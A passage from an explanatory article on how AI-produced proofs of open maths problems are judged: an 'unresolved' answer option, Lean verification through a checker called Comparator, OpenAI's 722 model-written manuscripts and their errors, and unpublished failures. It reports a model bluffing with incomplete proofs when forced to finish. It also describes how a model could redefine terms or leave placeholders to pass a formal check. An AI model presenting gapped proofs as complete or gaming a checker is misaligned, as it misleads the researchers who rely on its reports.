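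The researchers found that nine of the proofs concerned conjectures that were listed as open but had already been settled in a later preprint, even though models had twice filtered the list for such cases. In three of the nine, the model gave an argument of its own.

### "Unresolved" as an answer

Jenne and colleagues let the first model return "unresolved" instead of "proof" or "counterexample". Its instructions described a claimed proof with a gap as "far worse than an honest UNRESOLVED". If any step depended on a claim that the model had neither proved nor cited, it had to return "unresolved" and state the remaining gap precisely.

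The model chose "unresolved" for 118 of the 200 conjectures. The instructions for the later attempts pushed harder for a solution and told the models not to give up just because a problem was open, but the models still left 78% and 82% of the conjectures they tried unresolved. In First Proof's June test, by contrast, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had to keep going until it had a complete proof, and it bluffed on several problems. Models will often use the "unresolved" option when they have it, but the comparison doesn't prove that offering it reduces bluffing, because the models and problems differed.

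An "unresolved" answer can still contain errors. One attempt reported that a central inequality in an earlier attempt was false. A typical unresolved attempt contained five to eight statements with proofs, and the researchers write that reading them gives the impression that a solution is close. But longer attempts, or those with more proved statements, were no more likely to lead to a resolution in the next round. Of the 11 proofs from the last round, seven built on the earlier attempts and four took a different approach.

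### Sixty-eight conjectures with Lean as the judge

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoided having to judge whether a proof is complete by requiring proofs in Lean. Bloom selected 68 open conjectures whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

A program called Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, decided whether a solution counted. It checked that the proof established exactly the approved statement, relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and passed when rechecked outside the model's environment. It also compared every definition in the statement with the original, because a model could otherwise redefine a term and make the conjecture trivially true. It automatically rejected any proof that replaced a hard step with "sorry",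 Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

Of the five models tested, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, and disproved problem 74, about networks that are almost *bipartite*. In these networks, two colours are nearly enough to give linked points different colours. Erdős and his co-authors had suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, no matter how slowly the number of exceptions grew. Astra showed that if the number grows slowly enough, three colours are always enough.

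With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra resolved three more conjectures, for a total of five out of 68. One was problem 1, from 1931, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. The extra attempts brought the total cost to over $220,000. Comparator accepted nothing from the 172 complete attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures.

Most of the human work came before the test. Where a problem had several possible readings, Bloom picked the one that best captured its spirit, and he checked each of the 18 statements that a program had newly translated into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which deciding what a problem meant was harder. An AI agent working on problem 741 disproved the claim for one meaning of the word "density" in the problem and proved it for another. The claim is still open for a third meaning.

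Lean may accept a proof that nobody understands yet. Adamczewski and Bloom are confident that the five proofs are correct, but they write that mathematicians haven't properly digested them. A failed attempt is less informative than an accepted proof because the obstacle may have been Lean rather than the mathematics, as in MA-ProofBench.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Liu, they cover 372 families of results and came from about 4,000 attempted problems. Many came with Lean proofs, but about half were unverified at release. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026).

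Within days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, but that figure doesn't measure the error rate, because few people can have read most of the manuscripts by then.

Closer reading found more mistakes, including those that OSVERIFY caught in 11 preprints, which did not overturn the preprints' main conclusions. Liu's references indicate that the preprints are part of this release, and according to Liu, OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes. The 11 include work on a four-dimensional version of the Kakeya problem, which concerns sets that contain a line segment in every direction. All 11 deal with central problems, so they may not be typical of the other manuscripts.

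A month earlier, OpenAI had claimed that a smooth fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time when an outside force pushes it, and had released a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines. The better-known question, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, concerns fluids without such a force. Liu reports that researchers disputed who deserved credit for the result and whether the formal statement matches the informal one. The doubt about the formal statement is the same kind of problem as in Erdős 728, but this statement is much harder for people to check.

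On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof for the case without an outside force, with about 600,000 lines of Lean. When Liu wrote the notes that month, nobody had independently checked it, and the numerical part wasn't public. On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is a short note and a Lean file of reportedly 17 million lines. Nobody can read that much, so confidence in the result will depend on the software that checks the file and on agreement that the formal statement matches the conjecture.

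### How the verdicts compare

| Record | Who chose the problems | Who judged the answers | Time to a verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Nobody: every problem the website listed as open | The agent itself, then mathematicians | About two months, with later corrections | 13 of 700 addressed, four apparently new |
| Jenne and colleagues | A random draw, after filtering by models | Another instance of the same model | No expert verdict yet | 125 of 200 with a proposed resolution |
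| Adamczewski and Bloom | Bloom, for interest and difficulty | Lean, through Comparator | At the end of the attempt, after 15 to 16 hours for the two successes | 2 of 68 resolved, 5 with extra attempts |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, with Lean for many results, then outside readers | Days for the first errors, with many results still unchecked | 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 problems |

The outcomes can't be ranked. Aletheia addressed 1.9% of its problems and Astra resolved 2.9%, but most of Aletheia's answers were already in the literature, while Astra solved problems that specialists had worked on for decades. The 62.5% in the random sample is far higher mainly because it counts proposals. It also includes conjectures that perhaps nobody had tried to settle.

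The slowest verdicts were on questions that Lean can't settle, such as what Erdős meant and whether someone had published the result in 1981. Those questions took up much of the DeepMind study's two months and were the ones on which its count kept changing. A fast verdict from a model, as in the random sample, doesn't answer any of them.

### Failures that nobody publishes

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao observed that "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody can work out a success rate without knowing the number of attempts. OpenAI's figure of 4,000 problems helps only a little. If each of the 372 families of results answered a different one of those problems, the model produced something that OpenAI thought worth releasing for about 9% of them, but what it wrote about the other 3,600 is still unknown.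 It may have admitted that it couldn't solve them, or written confident but wrong proofs that someone caught before release. For a reader who has just received an answer from a similar model, which of these it did matters more than the number of successes.

Lists of solved problems have the same limitation. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 110 problems that were open at the start of 2026 and now have a solution, though four of the solutions are still awaiting verification. For 55 of the problems, the published material credits an AI system with the key mathematics. When the researchers rechecked an earlier version of the list, they removed two problems, one because the answer was already in the literature and the other because someone had refuted the solution.

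Yao and colleagues then gave seven AI agents 40 of the solved problems without web access. The best agent solved seven. With web access, the best solved 27, nearly always after finding the published solution. The agents had limited budgets and had to write their proofs in Lean, so the test may understate their ability. Still, someone who knew only about the 55 successes would probably expect a much better result.

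Vague failures are the least likely to appear in print. A false proof sometimes makes news when an expert refutes it, but an answer without a definite argument gives an expert nothing to refute. Feng and colleagues are unusual in counting their 137 flawed answers and promising to publish the raw text. Jenne and colleagues also plan to release all of their models' responses, including the unresolved ones. Jiang and colleagues argue that a record of AI research should cover the exact target statement, the cost, any human help and the history of reviews. With such records, specialists could count how many failed answers contained contradictions, how many were vague at the hard step and how many stated the gap openly.
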